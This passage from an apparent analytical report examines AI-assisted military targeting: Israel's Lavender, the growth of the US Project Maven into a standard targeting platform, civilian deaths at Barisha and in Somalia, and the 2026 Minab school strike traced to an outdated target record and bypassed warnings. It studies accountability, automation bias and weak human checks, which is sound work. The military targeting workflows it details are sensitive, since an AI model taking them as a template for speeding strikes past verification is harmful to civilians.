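The legal case against the short reviews does not depend on how Lavender works. Some Israeli units checked more carefully, which suggests that better precautions were feasible at least some of the time. The IDF responds that feasibility depended on the scale of Hamas's attack, its tunnels and its practice of hiding among civilians. Several of Abraham's sources agreed that Hamas operated from civilian areas, but added that the army routinely bombed suspected militants in homes where no military activity was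 taking place.

Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI also served to make mass bombing look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. A system that produces a file for every building makes this possible, because a lawyer who reads one file at a time cannot see the overall pattern. The argument concerns the files' effect and does not show that the developers intended it.

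Few people have been held accountable for the strikes. Kingsley reported that by December 2024 the IDF had dismissed two officers over the air campaign, both for a drone strike that killed foreign aid workers. A military panel was investigating hundreds of other strikes, and prosecutors had not charged anyone. South Africa's genocide case against Israel at the International Court of Justice also raises the question of whether software made crucial targeting decisions. In 2025, under outside pressure, the supplier Microsoft withdrew some services from an Israeli military unit.

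More soldiers described the targeting in *NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor that won the Special Jury Prize at the Venice film festival in September 2026. A month later, Netanyahu ordered the investigation and prosecution of soldiers who appear in the film (Akram-Boshar, 2026, *Netanyahu Orders Investigation and Prosecution of Israeli Soldiers in NAZA*). Neither Abraham's 2024 report nor Kingsley's names the officers who accepted the result of Lavender's accuracy test or set its threshold.

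## Project Maven's growth from pilot to standard system

More is publicly known about the history of the United States' target-finding software than about that of Lavender or the Gospel. Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to detect objects in drone video. By September 2026 its main product, the Maven Smart System, had more than 100,000 users. Several companies and Pentagon offices have built, run and handed over parts of it, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for how well it works.

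### From drone video to a shared platform

In April 2017 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, created a team to bring machine learning into military intelligence and put Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, in charge. Cukor later said that staff had been spending 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Google supplied early technology but left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir then became the main industry partner.

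The first detection models reached the wars in Iraq and Syria, and an air base in Somalia, in December 2017. Pirate Wires quotes Cameron Stanley, who once led the project and is now the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as saying the team had assumed that AI would work once soldiers had it. Pirate Wires reports that at first it did not, and blames the organisation, because the models could detect cars and people but the military still passed information around on whiteboards, slides, paper and email. Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026), which draws on more than 200 interviews, reports figures that suggest the software was at fault. The first models were less than 30 percent accurate in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 percent. The two accounts could both be true if the models worked on scenes like their training footage and failed elsewhere.

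The 18th Airborne Corps, an Army formation that deploys at short notice, helped turn the models into a working system. In exercises called Scarlet Dragon, its soldiers practised finding, approving and firing on targets while developers revised the software in 90-day cycles. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of the exercises based on interviews and a visit, counted at least 21 participating companies. The exercises also changed Maven from a tool for intelligence analysts into one for directing artillery and air strikes.

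The system then spread quickly. A May 2024 contract worth up to $480 million initially covered five of the military's 11 combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations. A year later the Pentagon raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every combatant command was using Maven by March 2026. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes a senior Pentagon official as saying that the number of users had doubled from about 50,000 in January, after the American campaign against Iran began.

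On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered officials to make the Maven Smart System a "program of record" by the end of September. Such a programme has its own line in the defence budget and a place in the department's five-year plan. An analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) that a programme can have no more permanent position in the department.

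The Marine Corps extended Maven accounts to authorised personnel at every level of its covered commands from 1 October, according to Vincent (2026) in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*. The Coast Guard, which belongs to a different department, also plans to adopt the system, according to Harper (2026) in *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*. Maven now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting as well as targeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

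*Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes Stanley as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. A single system saves analysts a lot of copying. It may also remove a check, because people who compare separate systems sometimes notice that one is wrong.

### The parts and who maintains them

The Maven Smart System's detection models search drone video and satellite images and draw a yellow box around anything they recognise. The platform places these detections on a map alongside radar, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly forces. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. A user can then select a detection and enter it in a target workflow, which Stanley demonstrated in March 2026 as "left click, right click, left click". The software proposes aircraft or other weapons and compares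 them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user chooses one, sends the order and watches the result in the same display.

*XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes a 2023 exercise in which detection models found training equipment at bases in North Carolina and Nevada. Staff passed the targets to an artillery brigade and an air operations centre. The artillery fired live rounds, and a B-52 dropped live bombs. Staff completed the review of sensitive targets within two hours.

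Palantir later added language models through its Artificial Intelligence Platform, which connects them to the data in Maven. Users can ask questions in ordinary language, look for patterns across thousands of detections, and request possible courses of action. The models also help staff work out which intelligence they may share with allies.

| Part | What it does | Who makes and maintains it |
|---|---|---|
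| Detection models | Find and label objects in video and satellite images | Various contractors; the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over their production in 2022 |
| Data fusion | Combines sensor feeds and records on one map | Palantir makes the software; the Defense Department owns the data |
| Display and target workflow | Turns a detection into a target, suggests weapons, passes on orders | Palantir makes the software; the Chief Digital and AI Office runs the programme |
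| Language models | Answer questions, summarise, suggest courses of action | Anthropic made the model used up to early 2026; Palantir connects it to Maven |

The last arrangement became uncertain in 2026, when Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over limits on military use.

Officials describe the ownership of the whole system differently. Vincent quotes a Marine Corps message that calls it "government-owned, contractor-operated", whereas Stanley called it "Palantir's software-as-a-service product". An online encyclopedia article, *Project Maven*, may explain the difference. It says Palantir kept the rights to its core platform, and the government obtained the rights to the Maven-specific logic that runs on it. If that is right, the Pentagon could take its data and rules to another supplier but would need a new platform to run them on. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that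 making Maven the military's main command platform would "lock them in for a decade".

The same official distinguished a platform that shows people the situation from one that commanders use to direct attacks. Maven started as the first and is increasingly used as the second. It remains decision support as long as a person orders each strike, so a proposed United Nations treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not cover it, although it is used in nearly every step before the order.

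### Speed, staffing and accuracy

*U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a 2024 summary of reporting by Bloomberg, gives the best-known figures for Maven's accuracy: about 60 percent, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. These figures describe the models of that time and should not be applied to the system of late 2026. CSIS reports that performance has improved dramatically since 2024, but the figures in its guide measure speed and output rather than accuracy.

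A commander would learn little from a single accuracy figure. Suppose a valley contains 100 trucks. One model finds 60 of them and raises no false alarms, but misses the other 40. Another finds 95 but also labels 95 sheds and boulders as trucks, which analysts must then rule out. Neither result shows whether a truck is military or civilian.

Maven's supporters often cite a claim about staffing. Probasco reports that the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with about 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 and was reputed to be the most efficient in American military history. But the corps did so in exercises, against practice targets. Exercises can measure how quickly a team handles targets, but they can't show how often it would mistake a civilian site for a military one.

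The figure of 20 also includes only the people in the cell. Company engineers worked beside the soldiers, teaching them the system and collecting complaints. Other companies supplied the detection models, and by the end of 2017 people had labelled 150,000 images by hand. Maven reduced the work at the headquarters, but some of the labour had moved to suppliers and agencies.

The Army's next goal was for firing units to make 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to accept or dismiss targets. If a cell of 20 people made them all, its 72,000 seconds of combined working time each hour would allow 72 seconds per decision. If an analyst, an operator and a lawyer had to review each case, they would have 24 seconds apiece, close to the 20 seconds that one Israeli officer described. Probasco does not say that a cell this small would make every decision. Still, the calculation shows that a speed goal limits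 the time available for checking, even if nobody intends it to.

CSIS argues that Maven speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", because people can quickly validate what the models have labelled. This may be true, since analysts who spend less time copying have more time to think. However, CSIS cites no test of judgement, and in the automation-bias experiments many people who could have checked a machine's advice accepted it anyway.

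In the war with Iran, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. Stanley said that Maven helped them strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. These figures are larger than the earlier ones but no better as a measure of quality, because they include every strike whether or not it hit the right place. Maven may have played a part in the strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab.

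### The Barisha strike

An accurate detection can still lead to civilian deaths. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a farm labourer named Barakat was heading home from an olive press with two friends. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that most American surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

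Helicopters hit the vehicle, killing Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after an investigation by NPR, the American public radio network, but never released the results. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in Manson's book.

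This alert would count as a success in a test of the detection model, because the software found a real vehicle that people had missed. But the commander also needed to know who was inside, which an object detector cannot determine. During a raid, a vehicle approaching from nearby might be bringing reinforcements, so an alert about one could easily look like a warning. The unreleased review might show what else the commander knew and how much time they had to find out more.

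Without Maven, the Americans might never have noticed the three men. Better detection can therefore increase the danger to civilians if identification does not improve with it. The same alert could have saved the raiding force if the vehicle had carried fighters, which is a good reason to want such software. As far as the public record shows, the raid at Barisha lacked a reliable step between noticing a vehicle and deciding that it was hostile.

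The military first spoke publicly about Maven's role in particular strikes in February 2024, after bombing targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said computer vision had helped identify threats there. According to Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm, reports put the number of civilians killed in Iraq at up to three, and the Pentagon later admitted one casualty. Airwars identified the casualty as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* reports a different official finding, that two civilian deaths were "more likely than not". Moore's statement does not show whether an algorithm selected the place where al-Rawi died.

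### The Somalia study

In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept, an American news site, published a study that used data from Somalia to try to determine whether AI makes civilian deaths more or less common overall, which cannot be judged from one strike. The military had introduced Maven in December 2017 at Baledogle, a Somali air base used by American special forces. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) adds that Maven's models were first trained on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage. Colin Carroll, who led the project's integration work, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars.

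The study compares alleged American strikes in the two years before Maven's arrival with those in the two years after. The counts below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a summary of the Intercept article. The deaths per strike are calculated from those counts.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
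| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The larger number of strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional civilian deaths, since 153 strikes at the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike would have killed about 60 civilians. The higher death rate per strike accounts for the other 19.

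The higher rate of civilian harm might be due to chance. The rounded fractions imply that about 9 of the 64 earlier strikes and between 31 and 33 of the 153 later ones harmed civilians. If the underlying risk had not changed, a difference at least this large would appear roughly one time in four or five. This calculation assumes the strikes were independent, which was not entirely true. The increase in the number of strikes is much too large to be due to chance.

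Shortly before Maven arrived, President Donald Trump had also designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration relaxed the requirement that commanders have near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have led to more strikes, and the looser standard could have made each strike more dangerous to civilians.

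Comparing only the harm per strike would not separate Maven's effect from that of the new rules. Maven was meant to find more targets faster, so it may have caused some of the additional strikes, and a per-strike comparison would leave out that effect. Comparing total harm would include it, but would also attribute to Maven strikes that the new rules had made possible.

The Airwars data may also attribute some strikes by other forces to the United States. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* explains that Airwars uses broad criteria for including cases, partly because the United States has passed off covert strikes as the work of others. Such errors would distort the comparison mainly if they became more or less common after 2017.

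Official casualty figures are unconvincing. According to The Intercept (2020), US Africa Command at the time admitted to only two civilian casualties in Somalia in more than a decade, a woman and a child killed in April 2018, but its own documents listed seven reports of attacks in the first half of 2019 that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. If the command accepts so few reports of harm, it will have trouble learning whether its new software is making mistakes.

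The study therefore cannot separate Maven's effect from that of the new rules, as Shabibi acknowledges. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. If it did so routinely, researchers could compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules. They could also check whether strikes had already increased between the change of rules and Maven's arrival, or look at a country where the rules changed but Maven was absent.

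The study weakens the claim that AI made targeting safer, because nothing in the Somali data supports it. Palantir replied that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". That may be true of the current system, which differs greatly from the detection models of 2017, but Palantir gave no figures. It seems that nobody outside the military can tell whether early Maven made civilian deaths in Somalia more or less likely.

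### Integrators

A weak model, a misleading display or an untrained user could each have caused harm in these operations. The people who connected the model, display and users were often best placed to notice such problems. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) calls these people integrators. They work between an AI system's developers and its users, and must understand both.

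Müller and colleagues argue that the integrator's position creates risks that are usually assigned to no one. Developers may know little about war and users little about statistics, so each can misunderstand what the other expects. Integrators go unnoticed when they do their job well, and when something goes wrong, people tend to blame a design fault or a user error and overlook the connection between design and use. Integrators may also lack the power to act on what they know. For example, a contractor who objects to how a general uses a system can be overruled or dismissed.

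In one example, which involves no AI, Müller and colleagues attribute a security failure to the way people used a code rather than to the mathematics behind it. In 1942 American codebreakers worked out that Japan was planning to attack Midway, partly because Japanese forces kept reusing the same codeword for the island. The remedies Müller and colleagues propose include compulsory training and minimum standards of responsibility for integrators, good documentation, and regular discussions with users during and after installation.

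The paper concerns decisions to go to war rather than decisions about targets. Those who integrate a targeting system have a better chance of learning from its errors, because an inspection can often show whether a building was a depot or a school, while nobody can rerun history to see whether a war was necessary. Müller and colleagues also regard military procedures for using force as well rehearsed, which suggests that their warnings apply less strongly there. Still, Maven has the division between developers and users that they describe, and it has unusually many integrators.

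In the Scarlet Dragon years, the contractor ECS Federal recruited and replaced the companies that supplied algorithms. Another company, MORSE, tested the algorithms. Palantir built the display and workflow and sent engineers to exercises and deployments. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the work at the corps, constantly brought soldiers and developers together. When soldiers noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm less accurate, they told the developers, who improved it. Operators also switched off algorithms that had become less accurate. The Patriot crews lacked this feedback. These cases are good evidence that users can supervise AI when someone who understands it is close by.

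Project Maven depended heavily on a few people. In 2022 the Defense Department's inspector general praised the Maven team's contract management but told the team to document its methods more thoroughly. That year the Pentagon also began dividing the project. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency received the work on images and detection models, and the Chief Digital and AI Office received the text-based functions and paid for Palantir's licences. Congress held up the change, according to an official cited in *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* (Demarest, 2022).

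In a March 2026 memo, Feinberg reassigned these duties again. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) lists the main changes. The Chief Digital and AI Office takes over administration and support from NGA. The Pentagon's research and engineering office becomes the authorising official, which formally accepts the risks of running the system on military networks. An existing Army agreement with Palantir covers the contracts. Feinberg wrote that the change would bring rigorous testing and "clear lines of accountability". Putting one office in charge could well help, since different agencies had been responsible for the display and the detection models. But Manson said in April that the future of NGA's own Maven programme was still unclear, so that division may persist.

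Training had also fallen behind. Probasco told DefenseScoop that Maven had no formal training because it was not yet a program of record, and that the new status would push the services to provide it. She also thought Maven had succeeded because it had so little structure. Both are plausible. A loose structure suited a single corps working alongside engineers, but most of the 100,000 people who now have accounts probably do not have that support.

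The Marine Corps has told each command to name an implementation lead for Maven. This gives the integrator's role to an identifiable person, at least formally. Vincent describes the leads' duties as helping to provide accounts and coordinating with the leads above and below them. If the leads are also to catch the kind of fault that the soldiers at Scarlet Dragon caught, they will need the authority to switch off a model and direct contact with the people who can repair it.

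## The 2026 strike on the Minab school

American forces relied heavily on the Maven Smart System in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. On the first morning, at least one American Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to an adjacent base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard navy. A wall had separated it from the base for about ten years, but American target records still listed it as military.

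The Pentagon has not published its findings and says only that the investigation continues, so most evidence about the cause comes from anonymous officials. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible and traced the error to outdated data. Michigan Public (2026) carried a similar report from NPR. In July an American official told CNN that the failures went back years and involved several layers (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). The partisan newsletter *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a longer Bloomberg investigation from September.

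Two letters to the Pentagon list many of the same failures. Twenty-five Democratic senators signed a U.S. Senate (2026) letter on 13 July, and Senator Tim Kaine (2026) sent his own on 24 July. Both rely on press reports, so neither independently confirms them.

Senior officials have said little on the record. President Trump first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawks, but conceded in July that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, has denied that American munitions were involved in 38 other reported attacks on Iranian schools and health facilities. Airwars notes that his denial did not cover Minab.

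### The attack and the death toll

Public evidence, not just leaks, suggests that the missile was American. The New York Times verified a video of a Tomahawk hitting the base beside the school, and no other country in the war uses that missile. The Open Source Munitions Portal's *Fragments of U.S.-Made Missile Seen in Photos Taken by Iran* reports that fragments in Iranian photographs, reportedly taken at the school, match Tomahawk remains from Yemen. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that a map the Pentagon showed on 4 March marked a strike at Minab's location. An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck.

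The missile probably did not stray from another target. Human Rights Watch found from satellite images that munitions had directly hit at least eight buildings in the compound, and probably ten. The entry holes in several roofs pointed to accurate guided weapons. People familiar with the strike said the school building itself was on an American target list, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*.

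The time of the attack is less certain. A satellite image shows the school intact at 10:23 a.m., and the first video of the damage appeared online at 11:47. Iranian officials put the strike at about 10:45. But Abdollah Karyanipak, who lost two sons, told The Washington Post that he reached the school at about 11:20, after a call asking parents to collect their children, and was waiting outside when the first explosion came.

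The timing of events affects whether anyone could have stopped the attack partway through. Just Security's legal analysis *When Intelligence Fails* describes three missiles, while Bloomberg's account mentions two. According to Just Security, the principal moved pupils to a prayer room and called their parents after the first missile, and the second hit that room. If so, someone might have had time to see the result of the first strike and cancel the rest. Karyanipak, however, remembered two more blasts only five or ten seconds after the first. An Iranian teachers' association said that the school had announced its closure shortly before the explosion, so the calls to parents may have come before the first missile.

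Counts of the dead differ, partly because Iran shut down most of the internet and outside investigators could not safely contact witnesses.

| Death toll | Origin of the figure | Reported in |
|---|---|---|
| At least 165 civilians, many of them children | NPR, March | Michigan Public |
| 168 people | Iranian state media, 4 March | Human Rights Watch |
| At least 175 people, most of them children | Iranian officials | The New York Times |
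| 168 children and 14 adults | Iranian state media | Cohen |
| About 120 children, at least 175 people in total | Senators, citing reports | U.S. Senate |
| Over 150 civilians, most of them children | Senator Kaine | Kaine |
| At least 123 children, more than 150 people in total | Bloomberg, September | Erfan |

The figure of 168 appears both as the total death toll and as the number of children killed, so someone may have confused the two. Human Rights Watch could only partly check the toll. It reviewed an official list of 57 names, at least 48 of them apparently children's, and found another 25 names on body bags, caskets and a sports federation's list, at least 15 of them children's. Of these 82 names, at least 63 appear to be children's. Images of the local cemetery showed at least 100 new graves. This evidence supports a very high toll but does not show which total is right.

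### How the error survived

People missed at least six chances to correct the wrong classification. The table lists them using the control loop described earlier. The Pentagon has not confirmed any of these failures, and the controllers' beliefs are inferences, because nobody involved has publicly explained their reasoning.

| Step | Status of the evidence | Controller | Likely false belief | Missing feedback | Check that would have stopped the strike |
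|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The building leaves the base, but its record stays the same | Satellite images for the wall; anonymous officials for the record | Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) or Central Command's intelligence staff | The building is still part of the base | New images of the site | Regular comparison of each record with a recent image |
| An analyst notes the change in 2019 | Anonymous sources; repeated in both letters | The analyst and the database's keepers | The remark will reach targeting staff | A link from the analyst's tool to the database | An automatic request to correct the record |
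| Later reviews change nothing | Anonymous sources; repeated in both letters | Reviewing analysts | The existing label is right | The 2019 remark | A rule that each review must use a new image |
| Commanders bypass warnings about old data | Anonymous sources; repeated in the 13 July letter | Senior commanders | The old records are good enough | Which of the old records are wrong | A block on any target whose record is out of date |
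| Central Command makes the coordinates | Anonymous people briefed on the inquiry | Targeting officers | The DIA has checked the building | A current satellite image | Looking at that image before passing on the coordinates |
| Lawyers and a commander approve the target | Inferred from normal procedure | Legal adviser and approving commander | The file describes a military building | The age of the evidence behind the label | Asking when anyone last looked at the site |

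The physical change was easy to see. Human Rights Watch dates the wall to between February and September 2016, The Washington Post to 2015, and The New York Times to between 2013 and 2016. By 2017 the building had its own street entrances and a sports field, and the base's nearby watchtowers were gone. The school's walls were later blue and pink. The school also had a website.

Responsibility for the record is harder to establish. The DIA keeps a database of thousands of potential targets, each with a "basic encyclopedia" number and an agency assigned to keep its entry current. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that the Minab entry was probably assigned to either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff. After specialists add a building to the database, its entry may go unreviewed until commanders consider a strike, according to a former senior defence official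 quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. The DIA had also given priority to Iran's missiles, China and North Korea over Iran's navy. A correct entry could therefore become wrong without anyone making a new mistake.

Outdated data may not fully explain the label. One of The Washington Post's sources said the building had been identified as a factory. Another said an arms depot in the same area was on the target list, but did not know whether someone had confused the two. If the file listed the school as a factory, investigators would need to find out whether the building had ever been one.

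The analyst's 2019 note is the most important evidence that the military could have known the site had changed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report, says that an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to the official target database. The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. At Minab the correction apparently went into a working system that the people choosing targets did not use, whereas in the invented bus depot example it went to a mailbox that nobody checked.

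In his letter, Kaine asks why the school stayed on the list after American intelligence "warned that it should be removed", whereas the press reports describe only a remark by one analyst that the site seemed to have changed. The difference affects who was at fault, because a formal recommendation to remove a target would have required an answer, while a remark in an unconnected tool might never have reached anyone with the authority to act on it.

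Analysts then reviewed the site several more times without updating the database. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. If that date is right, the imagery's age does not explain the error, because the wall, the entrances and the sports field already existed and the site would have looked like a school. Either the reviewers misread what they saw, or they accepted the existing label without looking closely.

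### The bypassed warnings

According to Common Dreams, three sources told CNN that senior officers at the next step did receive feedback, in messages saying that the intelligence behind the targets was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". Two of the three said the officers went ahead for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the platform staff use to develop targets.

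*知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a summary of CNN's report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, gives the fullest account of the pressure behind this decision. The Pentagon's leaders kept pressing for targets in the last days before the war. Analysts had time to update only the "high-level" ones, such as missile launchers and aircraft, which could move and posed the most direct threat to American forces. They did not update the records for many "low-level" targets, including the school.

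It made sense to check the most dangerous targets first. But a building that wasn't important enough to check before the first day probably didn't need to be bombed that day. Unlike a missile launcher, it would still be there after analysts had looked at a new image.

The demand for speed also fits poorly with what officers said publicly about the planning. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said on 2 March that American preparations had taken months and, in some cases, years. Hundreds of locations were added to the target list in the last weeks, according to The Washington Post, which could have overwhelmed the analysts. But a former senior official told the newspaper that he would be surprised if the Minab site had not already been on a list.

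Warnings that a record is old are easy to ignore because most old records are still correct. As an invented example, suppose that 600 records carry such a warning and that 2 percent of them describe a building whose use has changed. A commander who ignored the warnings would be right about 588 targets and might stop taking the warnings seriously, although strikes on the other 12 could kill hundreds of people. Acting on every warning could still take little work. If comparing a record with a new image takes 20 minutes, checking all 600 takes 200 hours, or one ten-hour day for 20 analysts.

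A stricter rule would have kept an old record off the strike list until someone had updated it. Such a rule could protect a real missile site because of a missed deadline, so commanders could allow exceptions if a named officer gave a reason for each target. The officer would then at least have had to consider Minab separately from the other old records.

### Coordinates, vetting and legal review

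Officers at Central Command turned the DIA's data into coordinates for the missile, according to people briefed on the preliminary findings. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, CNN) reported the same. The DIA's coding still labelled the school as military. The New York Times explains that intelligence officers are expected to check such data, when it is old, against images or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA). In March, investigators did not yet know whether the DIA had newer information or why nobody had double-checked the data.

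Several checks should have taken place between consulting the database and firing the missile. Human Rights Watch (2026) lists practices that American forces had adopted in recent years, such as using several intelligence sources and consulting with teams that study the civilian surroundings. The Pentagon had since cut much of the staff for this work. An account in The Intercept (2026) describes another safeguard, examining the target and nearby civilians as close to real time as possible.

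*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that human reviewers would have looked at targets again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If something seemed odd, they could ask for computer-vision software to compare old and new images. Nobody has said publicly whether they did so for Minab. This safeguard depended on reviewers already suspecting a change, and those with only outdated information had little reason to suspect one.

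American doctrine makes it optional to vet the intelligence behind a target, according to The Decoder. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether this included formal vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

The legal review probably used the same data. Just Security places the main failure in target development, phase 2 of the targeting cycle, and argues that a legal review based on the DIA's label would not have exposed the error. A lawyer told that a building belongs to a naval base can check whether the law permits an attack on a naval base. The estimate of civilian harm would also have relied on the wrong label. A three-star commander usually approves targets, but nobody has publicly identified who approved this one.

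These reviews were therefore less independent than they looked, as were the matching radar reports that misled the Patriot crews in 2003. If every reviewer relied on the same label, a recent photograph might have been a better check than another approval.

### What AI did in the campaign

Officials have confirmed that AI played a large part in the campaign. In March Admiral Cooper said that American forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sort data, and that people would always decide what to shoot. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, Maven helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons. Anonymous sources told The Washington Post that Maven suggested targets, supplied precise coordinates and ranked them by importance.

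Accounts differ on the role of Claude, the Anthropic language model connected to Maven at the time. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to The New York Times, Claude worked with Maven and other software to point out places of interest to intelligence officers, but did not directly create targets. Albergotti describes Claude as scanning and summarising documents. The Decoder may have attributed the whole system's work to Claude.

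None of this establishes what AI did with the Minab file. Air Force Times reports that more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether Maven had identified the school as a target. The Pentagon has not answered publicly.

### Whether AI contributed to the strike

Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they described as a common human mistake in wartime. The chronology supports their account, since the label was already wrong several years before the war and an analyst's remark had already failed to reach the database. Neither failure required a language model. Albergotti's sources also said that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, while Minab was a fixed site that planners would have chosen long before.

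Albergotti also argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have revealed the school. That is a good argument for giving the task to software, but it doesn't show what the software in use did. His article appeared in March, before investigators submitted their report, and its claim that suspicion of AI had "turned out to be wrong" was premature.

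Critics accept that people created the error but argue that the software may have made it harder to notice. Just Security suggests that if Maven took in the old label without checking it, it may have "laundered" the label by making it look like a fresh analysis. An analyst who opens an old database entry can see its age, but the same entry may look recently examined when it appears on a modern map next to a ranking and a recommended weapon. Automation bias would make this worse, although nobody has published evidence that it affected the Minab reviewers.

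Bloomberg's September investigation gives the critics more support. In Erfan's summary, officials involved in the unreleased review listed overreliance on AI among several causes, along with old intelligence and staff cuts. Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not for Minab. This supports a narrower claim than Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blames AI for the strike.

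If those staff expected this, they were relying on a safeguard that did not exist. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. This reply is consistent with Maven having worked as designed, but a system that works as designed can still contribute to an accident if its users misunderstand what it does. The Patriot officer who called launchers to ready made a similar mistake about what his system would do.

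After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines intelligence and flags inconsistencies that people have missed. This suggests that the military could have asked for such a check earlier. It does not prove that the company was at fault, since companies often add safeguards after an accident.

The reports of bypassed warnings weaken the laundering argument. If senior commanders were warned that the data was old, the software had not hidden its age from them. Both accounts can be true if commanders saw the warnings while the officers preparing individual targets saw only a Maven entry with no sign of the data's age. CNN's sources blamed the decision to ignore the warnings, which would place the decisive failure with the commanders.

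Even if the software had no fault, AI may also have contributed by making so many strikes possible. If CSIS is right that Maven allowed ten times as many strikes on the first day, commanders without it would have had to choose about 100 targets and might have left out a low-level building. A day's delay could have saved almost everyone, because the school was already sending its pupils home when the missile hit. But Iran's navy was a top priority in this war, so the base might have been on a shorter list too.

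Preparing more targets can also make checking less reliable. Suppose that 2 percent of nominated targets are wrong. If staff prepare 100 targets and catch 90 percent of the errors, an average of 0.2 wrong targets get through. If they prepare 1,000 and have time to catch only half the errors, the average rises to ten, so ten times as many targets lead to 50 times as many wrongful strikes. These rates are invented, and better software could instead help staff catch a larger share of errors. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports former officials' view that the AI systems largely did what they were programmed to do, while the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

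Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. For Minab, an inquiry could test this with ordinary records:

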